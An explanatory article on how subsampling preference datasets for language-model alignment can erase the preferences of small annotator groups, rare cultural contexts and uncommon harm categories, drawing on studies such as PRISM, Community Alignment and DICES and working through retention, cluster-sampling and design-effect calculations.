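# Whose Preferences Are Lost When Alignment Datasets Are Subsampled

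## What is preference data, and why do developers train on a small part of it?

Preference data are records of which of two answers somebody judged to be better. Developers of large language models use them late in training, in a stage they call alignment. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then usually learns from written examples of good answers. It can then follow instructions, but some of its replies are still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers use preference data to correct this, partly because people find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

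Annotators, the people who make the comparisons, differ in age, country, religion and politics, and they do not always make the same choices. Developers often subsample the comparisons, which means they train on only a small part of them. They may select this part at random or by a rule. Several research groups report that training on a tenth or a third of a dataset can match the average performance of training on all of it, but few researchers have directly tested whether the selected part still reflects the preferences of small groups.

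### One preference pair, from prompt to training

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

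The pair does not record why the annotator chose one answer over the other. Accuracy probably decided this case, but the annotator may also have liked the fuller sentence or the advice. Some interfaces collect more than a simple choice. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback that almost everyone reduces such ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer before training. The standard training format also has no field for the annotator, so a developer who later wants to know whose judgement a pair contains needs a separate record.

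Two methods of training on such pairs are common. In the older one, the developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Training on the South African pair adjusts this model so that the Ramaphosa answer scores higher than the Zuma answer. Only the reward margin matters, which is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen. The language model then writes answers, and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

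Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO needs much less computing, which helps explain its popularity. With either method, a pair the developer drops has no effect on this stage of training.

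### Labels from AI judges

Many preference labels now come from language models instead of people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey), Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. It has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 graded every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a common two-response version, the highest-scoring response is labeled as chosen, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected response.

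Other datasets combine human and model labels or use only model labels. GPT-4 also labelled Nectar, according to *Pref-CTRL* (2026), whereas people labelled the 161,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists more than ten models used as judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open Qwen models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a set-up where 34,000 pairs, a fifth of HH-RLHF, keep their human labels and a weaker language model labels the rest.

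An AI judge has no age, nationality or religion, so a dataset labelled by GPT-4 has no annotators from small groups to lose in subsampling. Its labels can still be biased. The textbook's publisher, Manning, gives a rule of thumb in its chapter summary that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data are biased but not very noisy. *TaP* (2025), which builds preference data with language models, found that AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among human annotators. Such a dataset probably contains less disagreement, so some minority views may be missing before anyone subsamples it.

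Human labels remain in demand. Lambert's textbook reports that academic experiments find AI labels comparable to human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and publish little of it.

### Reasons for subsampling

The most obvious reason is money. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.67 for one human preference label. The paper's own method needs a machine-generated score that costs about $0.005 per example. Human labels for 100,000 examples would cost $67,000, while scoring all of them by machine and paying people to label only the best third would cost about $22,600. Real contracts are larger. Lambert's lecture describes a typical one of about $500,000, in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the instructions are still being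 worked out.

Developers also pay for computing, and the expense grows with the number of pairs. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) pooled five safety datasets containing 259,000 pairs, judged much of the data redundant, and trained on 30,000 pairs, or 11.6%. This kept most of the safety gain from training on all the pairs. But selecting pairs also takes computation, and the more exact ways of estimating a pair's value can take longer than a developer will accept.

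Some developers select preference pairs to protect the model's other skills. Alignment training can weaken general abilities, a side effect known as the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to limit this tax by choosing which pairs to train on.

The reason for subsampling that most affects small groups is label noise. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that random errors flip some labels, and that a model trained on them learns a weakened version of the true preference, or nothing if the labels are completely random. They therefore keep pairs with large reward margins, where an error is less likely to have reversed the label. Their models trained on 10% of UltraFeedback scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, than models trained on the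 full dataset.

The argument assumes one correct scoring of answers, with errors scattered around it. If two groups of people score answers differently, the smaller group's honest labels look like errors relative to the larger group's scoring. Lambert's lecture lists whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal as an open question, but some pipelines already treat it as noise in practice. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), which draws on five preference datasets, applies an agreement filter that drops ties and every pair on which annotators disagree strongly.

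Often nobody can check what this kind of filter removed, because detecting disagreement requires at least two labels on the same pair. MultiPref, one of the datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), has four annotators for each pair, two crowdworkers and two experts. Another dataset in the same work has only one annotator for most comparisons, so nobody can tell a mistake from a minority opinion in those comparisons.

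### The reported gains

Two results are typical of many. In the first, Lee and colleagues scored the quality of every response in a dataset, then kept a third of the prompts, choosing those whose responses had high average scores and scored close to one another. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on the selected third of their UltraFeedback data, on a random third, and on all of it, using both DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no frozen reference copy of the model. The table gives the win rates for LLaMA-3-8B, which measure how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a fixed opponent's.

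| Test and training method | Random third | Selected third | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, SimPO | 33.1% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| Evol-Instruct, SimPO | 30.2% | 47.9% | 44.7% |
| AlpacaEval, SimPO | 4.90% | 25.24% | 17.54% |
| MT-Bench, DPO | 47.5% | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Evol-Instruct, DPO | 42.5% | 42.2% | 46.1% |
| AlpacaEval, DPO | 13.47% | 17.73% | 18.19% |

Training on the selected third gives better results than training on the full data with SimPO, and nearly as good results with DPO. In a smaller test on about 5,200 pairs with human labels, results differed only slightly between the training sets.

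The second result comes from *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their rule, LossDiff-IRM, scores each pair in two ways and keeps the pairs in the middle range on both. Training on the selected 50 to 64% of the data raised the average win rate by a relative 13.58% over full-data training, across several models and two training methods. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the average over four tests rose from 77.8% to 86.6%, a gain of just under 9 percentage points, which they report as 11.42%. Models trained only on the discarded pairs did worse than models trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so the same group's pairs might be kept for one model and dropped for another.

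Both teams measured success with AI judges. Lee and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o to compare their models with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4-Plus or Qwen3-32B to compare each model with the same model before preference training. Their instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for the judge, but did not mention whom an answer would suit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges may have biases of their own, and on the pairs with human labels their quality scores matched the human choice only about 68% of the time.

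Even with a perfect judge, an average win rate would not show who gained and who lost. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 matter mainly to a small group, and a model wins on 60% of both these prompts and the rest. After subsampling, it wins on 70% of the other 950 and on 30% of the 50. The average rises from 60% to 68%, and a developer who looks only at the average will report an improvement. Neither team broke its results down by groups of people. They could not have compared groups of annotators on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 was its only annotator.

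### Three things that can go missing

A "small group" in preference data may be a set of annotators, such as people over 70 or members of a religious minority. It may also be a set of prompts from a rare cultural context, where a good answer depends on local custom, law or language, or prompts about an uncommon category of harm, such as a rarely mentioned type of fraud. A developer can measure the loss for each group by its retention rate, the share of its examples that are selected, but a high rate for one group doesn't guarantee a high rate for another.

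In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, annotators from Nepal labelled 40. Of these, 36 are about emails, recipes and computer code, and 4 are about Nepali funeral customs, which appear nowhere else in the data. If a selection rule keeps the 36 and drops the 4, the retention rate is 90% for Nepali annotators but zero for the cultural context. If the developer instead keeps the four funeral prompts but takes the labels from GPT-4, the dataset retains the context but loses the judgement of people who know it. The dataset might also include ten pairs about swindling elderly relatives, and all ten could be kept or dropped in either case.

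The available records limit which of these losses anyone can count. Researchers can identify a prompt's harm category and subject from its text, at least roughly, even years later, but they can't identify an annotator's background that way.

### Selection before and after labelling

Developers select data at two points. Before labelling, they decide which prompts and responses to send out, and to whom. Alignment Data Map can be used at this point because it needs no labels to choose its third of the data. Lee and colleagues tested it on data that already had labels, however, so they did not themselves make the saving they calculate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares another such method with random choice in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers for judges to compare, and finds that random choice is hard to beat. After labelling, developers decide which labelled pairs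 to keep. LossDiff-IRM and any agreement filter work at this point.

Pairs discarded after labelling still exist, so anyone with access to them and to the annotators' records can compute retention rates and put pairs back. If a developer never asks a question, or never hires anyone from a group, no record of the missing preference exists. But only a selection rule applied after labelling can penalise an annotator for an unusual choice, because before labelling nobody has chosen yet.

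Many projects could subsample both before and after labelling, and the losses then compound. Suppose a developer sends a third of the prompts for labelling and keeps 64% of the labelled pairs, so about 21% of the original material reaches training. If 25% of the prompts from a rare cultural context pass the first step and 50% of those pass the second, one in eight remains. A context that made up 5% of the original prompts then makes up about 3% of the training data.

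## Do annotators' preferences differ by group?

Losing most of a group's pairs matters to the extent that the group would have chosen different answers from other annotators. If every group chose the same answers, the remaining pairs would teach the model the same preferences. Some of the evidence on whether groups differ comes from preference data, but more comes from ratings of how safe, harmful or hateful a text is, because those datasets more often have many people with known backgrounds judge the same item.

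### Who the annotators are

Two public preference datasets record their annotators' backgrounds in detail. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose, and rated up to four answers to each opening question on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched the US and UK samples to the census and set quotas elsewhere to give each world region similar weight. Even so, the participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

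The second dataset is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compares it with PRISM and with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where 28 people supplied most of the labels.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
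| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues wanted their annotators to mirror the users of generative AI in each country, and ran a second round of recruitment to find the groups they had missed. In India, 69% of the annotators were still men, and only 4% were 55 or older. Older people in general struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so the samples from all five countries exclude people who don't speak it.

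The team also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity. In France this meant keeping 225 of 505 people, which raised the share aged 55 or older from 7.7% to 17.3%. Both percentages equal about 39 people, so the selection apparently kept nearly all the older annotators and dropped younger ones. Subsampling can therefore increase a small group's share if the person doing it knows the annotators' demographics.

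### Answers too alike to reveal a difference

Annotators can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the dataset won't record this difference.

To find out how common this is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in each of the five countries. They used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with three answers that differed in values and one default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. Participants' scores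 varied widely on both scales in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of participants' scores.

The 41% leaves out every case where a participant chose the default answer, which happened from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. Many people were evidently content with the usual kind of answer even when they had alternatives, so the figure probably overstates how many users the models fail.

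The team then tested what a model could learn from such answers. GPT-4o labelled answers to PRISM's prompts as if it were an annotator who always preferred, for example, the more traditional one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels with DPO and measured how often its answers were more traditional than the original model's. When the candidate answers were drawn independently from one model, this happened 49% of the time, no better than chance. With PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models, it happened 56% of the time. The figure rose to 81% when a single model wrote four answers at once under an instruction to represent diverse values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to build Community Alignment.

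A simulated annotator with one fixed value produced these labels, so the experiment measures what can be learned from comparing the answers, not how real groups choose. It does mean that a small group can have a retention rate of 100% and still have no influence on a subject, if the answers its members compared did not differ in the way they cared about.

### Topics and favourite models

Kirk and colleagues looked for group differences in PRISM in two ways. They first sorted participants' opening questions into 22 topics and estimated how well gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked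 about abortion more than people from any other region.

A rule that drops whole topics would therefore affect some groups more than others, though usually only slightly. When the researchers clustered nearly identical questions, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random draws. One cluster, on whether God exists, included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People who asked the same question still differed in the answers they liked.

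Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred each model's answers to the others', using 6,669 conversations with 1,246 people. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B was seven places higher among participants from Africa, Llama-7B was seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each region contributed only part of the 1,246 participants, and random samples of 100 people disagreed so much that the top ten models came out almost evenly matched. The type of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial matters and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

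The survey for Community Alignment found much less difference between countries. Values varied widely within each country, but their spread looked similar in all five. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or a present for a niece, whereas PRISM encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects. If that is right, nationality makes a real difference in only a few pairs of an ordinary dataset, and a developer could lose those pairs without seeing any change in the average.

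### Ratings of safety and harm

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings, not preference pairs. Raters judged whether a chatbot had replied safely to users who were trying to provoke it. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. In the other part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Each of these conversations received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

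Some groups of raters agreed among themselves more than others did. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability, while White raters had the highest on two other measures, including the share who chose their group's most popular answer. These comparisons are rough because each ethnic group had between 13 and 25 members after quality checks. A group whose members agree with one another may also hold the same opinions as everybody else.

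*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) examined what the groups disagreed about by fitting simple rules that reproduced each group's majority verdict on the 350 conversations, then comparing the rules. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most demographic groups, the rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A developer who keeps only the overall majority's verdict loses those judgements before any subsampling.

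In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline cases, from 0 to 100. The content of a prompt, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The researchers also found small but statistically significant interactions between traits and content. For example, the weight people gave to harm to children varied with their ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation.

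The 2.3% is the wrong figure for predicting choices between two responses. Suppose people who have experienced online abuse rate everything ten points more harmful than others do. They would still choose the same response from a pair, because both ratings rise by ten points. A trait changes the choice only if it changes the weight a person gives to something that only one of the responses contains. The interactions measure such changes, and they are small in PluriHarms, so group membership would probably reverse a choice only when the two responses are close in other respects.

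### How much disagreement can groups explain?

Demographic differences leave most disagreement unexplained. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked whether some of it would remain under any grouping of the annotators. They measured polarization using a bar chart of each comment's ratings. If the ratings have a single peak, the bars only get shorter as one moves away from the tallest. The polarization score is the largest rise from one bar to the next, moving outward from the tallest bar, divided by the tallest bar's height. A score of 0 means one peak, and 1 means two separate peaks of equal height.

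Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5. Five choose 1, one chooses 2, one chooses 4 and three choose 5. The largest rise, from one person at 4 to three at 5, is two people, and the tallest bar has five, so the polarization is 2/5, or 0.4. If men gave all six low ratings and women gave all four high ones, gender would account for the whole split, because each group's own chart would have a single peak and a score of 0.

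For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for the least polarized group of three or more annotators. If even this group is polarized, no way of dividing the annotators can explain the disagreement, and they call the polarization that remains "inherent polarization." They often found it in two datasets on toxicity and hate speech, where most comments have five or six annotators, but found none in DICES.

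They suggest that, with so few annotators, the group that would explain the split may have no members among them. But the number of annotators also affects the measure in a simpler way. Any three people who give the same rating form a group with a polarization of 0. On a five-point scale, any eleven annotators must include three such people, and with the three possible answers in DICES (yes, no and unsure), seven are enough. DICES has about 70 or more ratings per conversation, so it was bound to score 0, and this score is not evidence that demographic groups explain its disagreements. The positive scores in the other two datasets mainly show that five or six labels are too few to attribute a split to any group.

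A second measure in the same study compares the average polarization within a real group, across many comments, with that within random groups of the same size. Counting the two parts of DICES separately, race had a significant effect in three of the four datasets and gender in two. On a scale from −1 to 1, no effect in DICES exceeded 0.14. The largest effect in any dataset was 0.53, for transgender annotators, but it is based on only 31 cases. Under the formula, a positive score means a group is unusually divided internally, but the accompanying text describes it as a sign of disagreement with everyone else, so only the size of these scores is safe to interpret.

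Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliably attributing polarization takes up to 20 annotators per item. Preference datasets rarely have nearly that many. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public ones have either a single annotator per item or one label that merges several people's choices.

### Is a dissenting label an error or a view?

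A developer who treats disagreement as noise assumes that the dissenters made mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

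They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
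| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The team read at most about 150 pairs from each dataset, so the individual percentages are approximate. Still, errors in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss, contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Most disagreements came from taste, style or an unclear prompt. A preference for short answers is real, but it need not be tied to any demographic group, and the study did not compare annotators by background. Disagreements over refusals are more likely to reflect group differences, given the differences in DICES and PluriHarms.

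Standard reward models capture little of these divisions. A common type converts the reward margin *m* between two responses into a predicted probability that people prefer the first, 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If seven of ten annotators prefer response A and training uses all ten labels, the best-fitting margin for that pair is about 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. But many developers reduce the ten labels to the majority's choice before training. Training then pushes the margin as high as it can, and the three dissenting labels have no effect, even though the pair was selected for the dataset.

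Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict the averaged HelpSteer2 scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart where they were sharply divided. Training on every annotator's label separately led to smaller score differences overall, but the differences were still similar for divided and agreed pairs. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response, instead of one number, was noticeably better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

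The study was possible only because the creators of the two datasets supplied the individual labels. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 samples and already excluded samples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it were using filtered data, whether or not they knew it. According to Xu and colleagues, the creators have since published the individual annotations.

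Another way to test for error is to check whether the dissenters misread the text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) did this with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. In 73% of the cases where two annotators differed over this, their highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The overlap was about as large as between annotators who chose the same label.

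Careless reading is therefore a poor explanation for most of these splits. The annotators seem to have noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds. HateXplain contains no information on their backgrounds, so despite the paper's title, we can't tell whether the outvoted annotators belonged to minority groups. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Training on the proportions of votes, or on each annotator's labels separately, did not eliminate this gap.

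### Separating carelessness from group opinion

Some dissenting labels are mistakes, and a developer who keeps every label will train on them. Oesterling and colleagues studied all 123 of Aroyo and colleagues' raters and found that some had misunderstood the task, marking a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written when the question was about the chatbot's reply. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, and the Community Alignment team removed more than 350 annotators. Both teams looked for signs such as suspicious speed, identical answers throughout, failed attention tests and poor written explanations. An annotator who always disagrees with the majority can still pass all of these checks.

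*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical method for distinguishing disagreement between groups from careless answers. Older methods assume that each item has one correct label, and they lower their estimate of an annotator's reliability whenever that person departs from the consensus. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per group, and that each annotator either gives their group's label or answers carelessly. It estimates the probability of a careless answer from all of that person's answers. If several members of a group dissent in the same way, the method treats this as the group's opinion. If one member often differs from the rest, it treats that person as unreliable, even if their dissent is sincere.

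In simulated data with five labels per item and a minority of 20%, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's true opinions, while older methods did worse the more often the two groups disagreed. Its estimates of annotator reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a leading older method. On real data, classifiers trained on its output predicted each group's politeness ratings better than the alternatives did, but the method made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings.

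The method needs many more labels as a group gets smaller. In another simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the opinions of a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, even 15 were too few. Probability accounts for much of this. If a developer assigns annotators at random, five labels per item will include nobody from the 30% group on 17% of items, and nobody from the 10% group on 59%. Reducing the 10% group's figure to 17% would take 17 labels per item, and a 2% group would need almost 90.

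No preference dataset has that many labels per pair, and deliberately assigning members of small groups to an item would be far cheaper than adding annotators at random. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring enough coverage of each group instead of just collecting more labels. They had to use existing annotations for their own tests on real data, and before training they removed every group that had supplied 5% or less of those annotations.

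## What does random subsampling do to a small group?

Random subsampling ignores who labelled each pair and which answer won, so on average every group keeps its share of the data. A small group can still end up with too few pairs for a model to learn its preferences, and sometimes with none. A calculation on a hypothetical dataset can show most of this. In the dataset, 1,000 annotators each label 50 pairs, for a total of 50,000. A small group of 20 annotators, 2% of the total, labels 1,000 of those pairs. The developer trains on 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the 50,000.

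### How many of the group's pairs survive

Each pair has a 2% chance of selection, so the group keeps 20 pairs on average, which is 2% of the new dataset. The standard deviation is about 4.4, and in roughly 95% of draws the group keeps between 12 and 28 pairs. The chance that it loses all 1,000 pairs is about one in 700 million.

The group's share of the labels determines how much it influences a model that learns one set of preferences for everybody. Random subsampling changes this influence very little, but with 2% of the labels, the group had little to begin with. If its members disagree with everyone else about a certain kind of answer, the majority outweighs them with or without subsampling.

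With fewer pairs from a group, researchers can estimate its preferences less precisely. Suppose they want to know how often its members prefer the more cautious of two answers. With *n* independent choices, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). For 20 choices, this is 22 percentage points, so an observed 60% is compatible with a true figure between 38% and 82%. If the true figure is 60%, a sample of 20 will fail to show a majority for the cautious answer about one time in four.

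An average over 20 pairs is about equally precise whether they were drawn from 1,000 pairs or a million. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, Kalton, Brick and Lê give the variance of an average as (1 − *f*)*S*²/*n*, where *S*² is the variance in the population and *f* is the fraction sampled. For 20 pairs out of 1,000, *f* is 0.02, so the factor (1 − *f*) reduces the variance by only 2%. A developer who keeps 2% of a very large dataset may therefore still have plenty of pairs from a small group.

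The 20 pairs also cover everything the annotators worked on, including recipes and computer code. Some pairs are contested, meaning that groups of people tend to choose differently on them. If one in ten of the group's pairs is contested, a draw contains two of these on average, and 13% of draws contain none. These figures don't directly predict a reward model's errors, because the model can also learn from similar pairs that other people labelled. But where the group differs from those people, those people's labels can teach the model the wrong answer for the group.

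### When a whole category disappears

If a category has *k* preference pairs and the developer keeps a random fraction *f* of the dataset, the chance of losing every pair in the category is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. When *f* is 2%, a category of harm with 50 pairs keeps one pair on average. It loses all of them in 36% of draws and keeps exactly one in another 37%. The category would need about 150 pairs for a 95% chance of keeping at least one, and one pair is unlikely to teach a model much.

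The studies that report good results from subsampling usually kept much more than 2%. The table gives the chance of losing a whole category at different sampling rates.

| Pairs in the category | Developer keeps 2% | Developer keeps 10% | Developer keeps a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 13% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 2% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 150 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

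Randomly keeping a tenth or a third of a dataset almost never eliminates a category of 50 pairs, but it leaves only about 5 or 17 of them. Smaller categories are still at risk of disappearing, and real datasets contain them. Of the 38,183 texts that participants wrote in PRISM, an automatic moderation tool flagged 52 as violent and 13 as asking for or giving instructions for self-harm. These counts are of single texts, not preference pairs, and Kirk and colleagues warn that the tool may miss harmful material, but the counts give an idea of how small a category can be.

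### Drawing people instead of pairs

The developer could also reach 1,000 pairs by drawing 20 annotators at random and keeping all 50 pairs from each. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* calls this one-stage cluster sampling. The expected number of pairs from the small group is still 20, but no draw can produce exactly 20, because the group's pairs now come in blocks of 50.

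| Group members drawn | Pairs from the group | Share of the new dataset | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 67% |
| One | 50 | 5% | 28% |
| Two or more | 100 or more | 10% or more | 6% |

In about two-thirds of draws, nobody from the group remains. In most of the others, one person represents the whole group and has two and a half times the weight the group had in the full dataset. If the developer instead draws pairs individually, about 13 of the group's 20 members keep at least one pair.

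Drawing pairs is therefore safer, but some training methods need several labels from the same person. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models that treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. Since some people are faster than others, it helps to compare response times within one annotator's choices. Ivey and colleagues' method for separating carelessness from group opinion also relies on many answers from each person. In the example, drawing pairs at random leaves 74% of annotators with one pair or none, which makes either method hard to use.

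Developers also sample people when they recruit annotators, whether or not they later subsample the data. HH-RLHF had 28 main annotators, and Kirk and colleagues list another early, widely known dataset with 40. If a developer hired at random from a population in which the group makes up 2%, a team of 28 would include no one from the group 57% of the time, and a team of 40 would include no one 45% of the time. Real recruitment isn't random, so the true risk may be higher or lower.

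PRISM's 1,500 participants include 31 Muslims, or 2.1%. A random draw of 100 participants would include no Muslims about 12% of the time, and a draw of 50 would include none about 35% of the time.

### Fifty labels from one person

The group's original 1,000 pairs contain less information than 1,000 independent labels would, because only 20 people labelled them. An annotator who likes short answers will probably choose them repeatedly, so the fiftieth label adds less than the first. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients grouped by clinic, describes the extreme case in which everyone in a cluster is identical. Measuring more than one of them then has no advantage, and the effective sample size is the number of clusters. In the small group each annotator is a cluster, so the effective sample size in that case would be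 20.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally precise. For clusters of equal size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

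design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Here a cluster is one annotator's labels, so *m* is 50. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The group's 1,000 pairs are then worth about 170 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points. Without the correlation it would have been 3.1.

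Cutting the 1,000 pairs to 20 therefore removes 98% of the group's pairs but only about 89% of the information in them. The 20 remaining pairs come from about 13 different people, so little of their information is redundant. Their design effect is only about 1.1, so they carry as much information as about 18 independent pairs. The margin of error roughly triples, whereas it would have grown sevenfold if the labels had been independent.

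The result depends on ρ, and 0.1 is only an assumption. In educational research, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, but the full range is very wide. The table shows the group's effective number of pairs at several values of ρ.

| ρ | Worth of all 1,000 pairs | Margin | Worth of 20 random pairs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 points | 20 | 22 points |
| 0.05 | 290 | 6 points | 19 | 22 points |
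| 0.1 | 170 | 7.5 points | 18 | 23 points |
| 0.2 | 93 | 10 points | 17 | 24 points |

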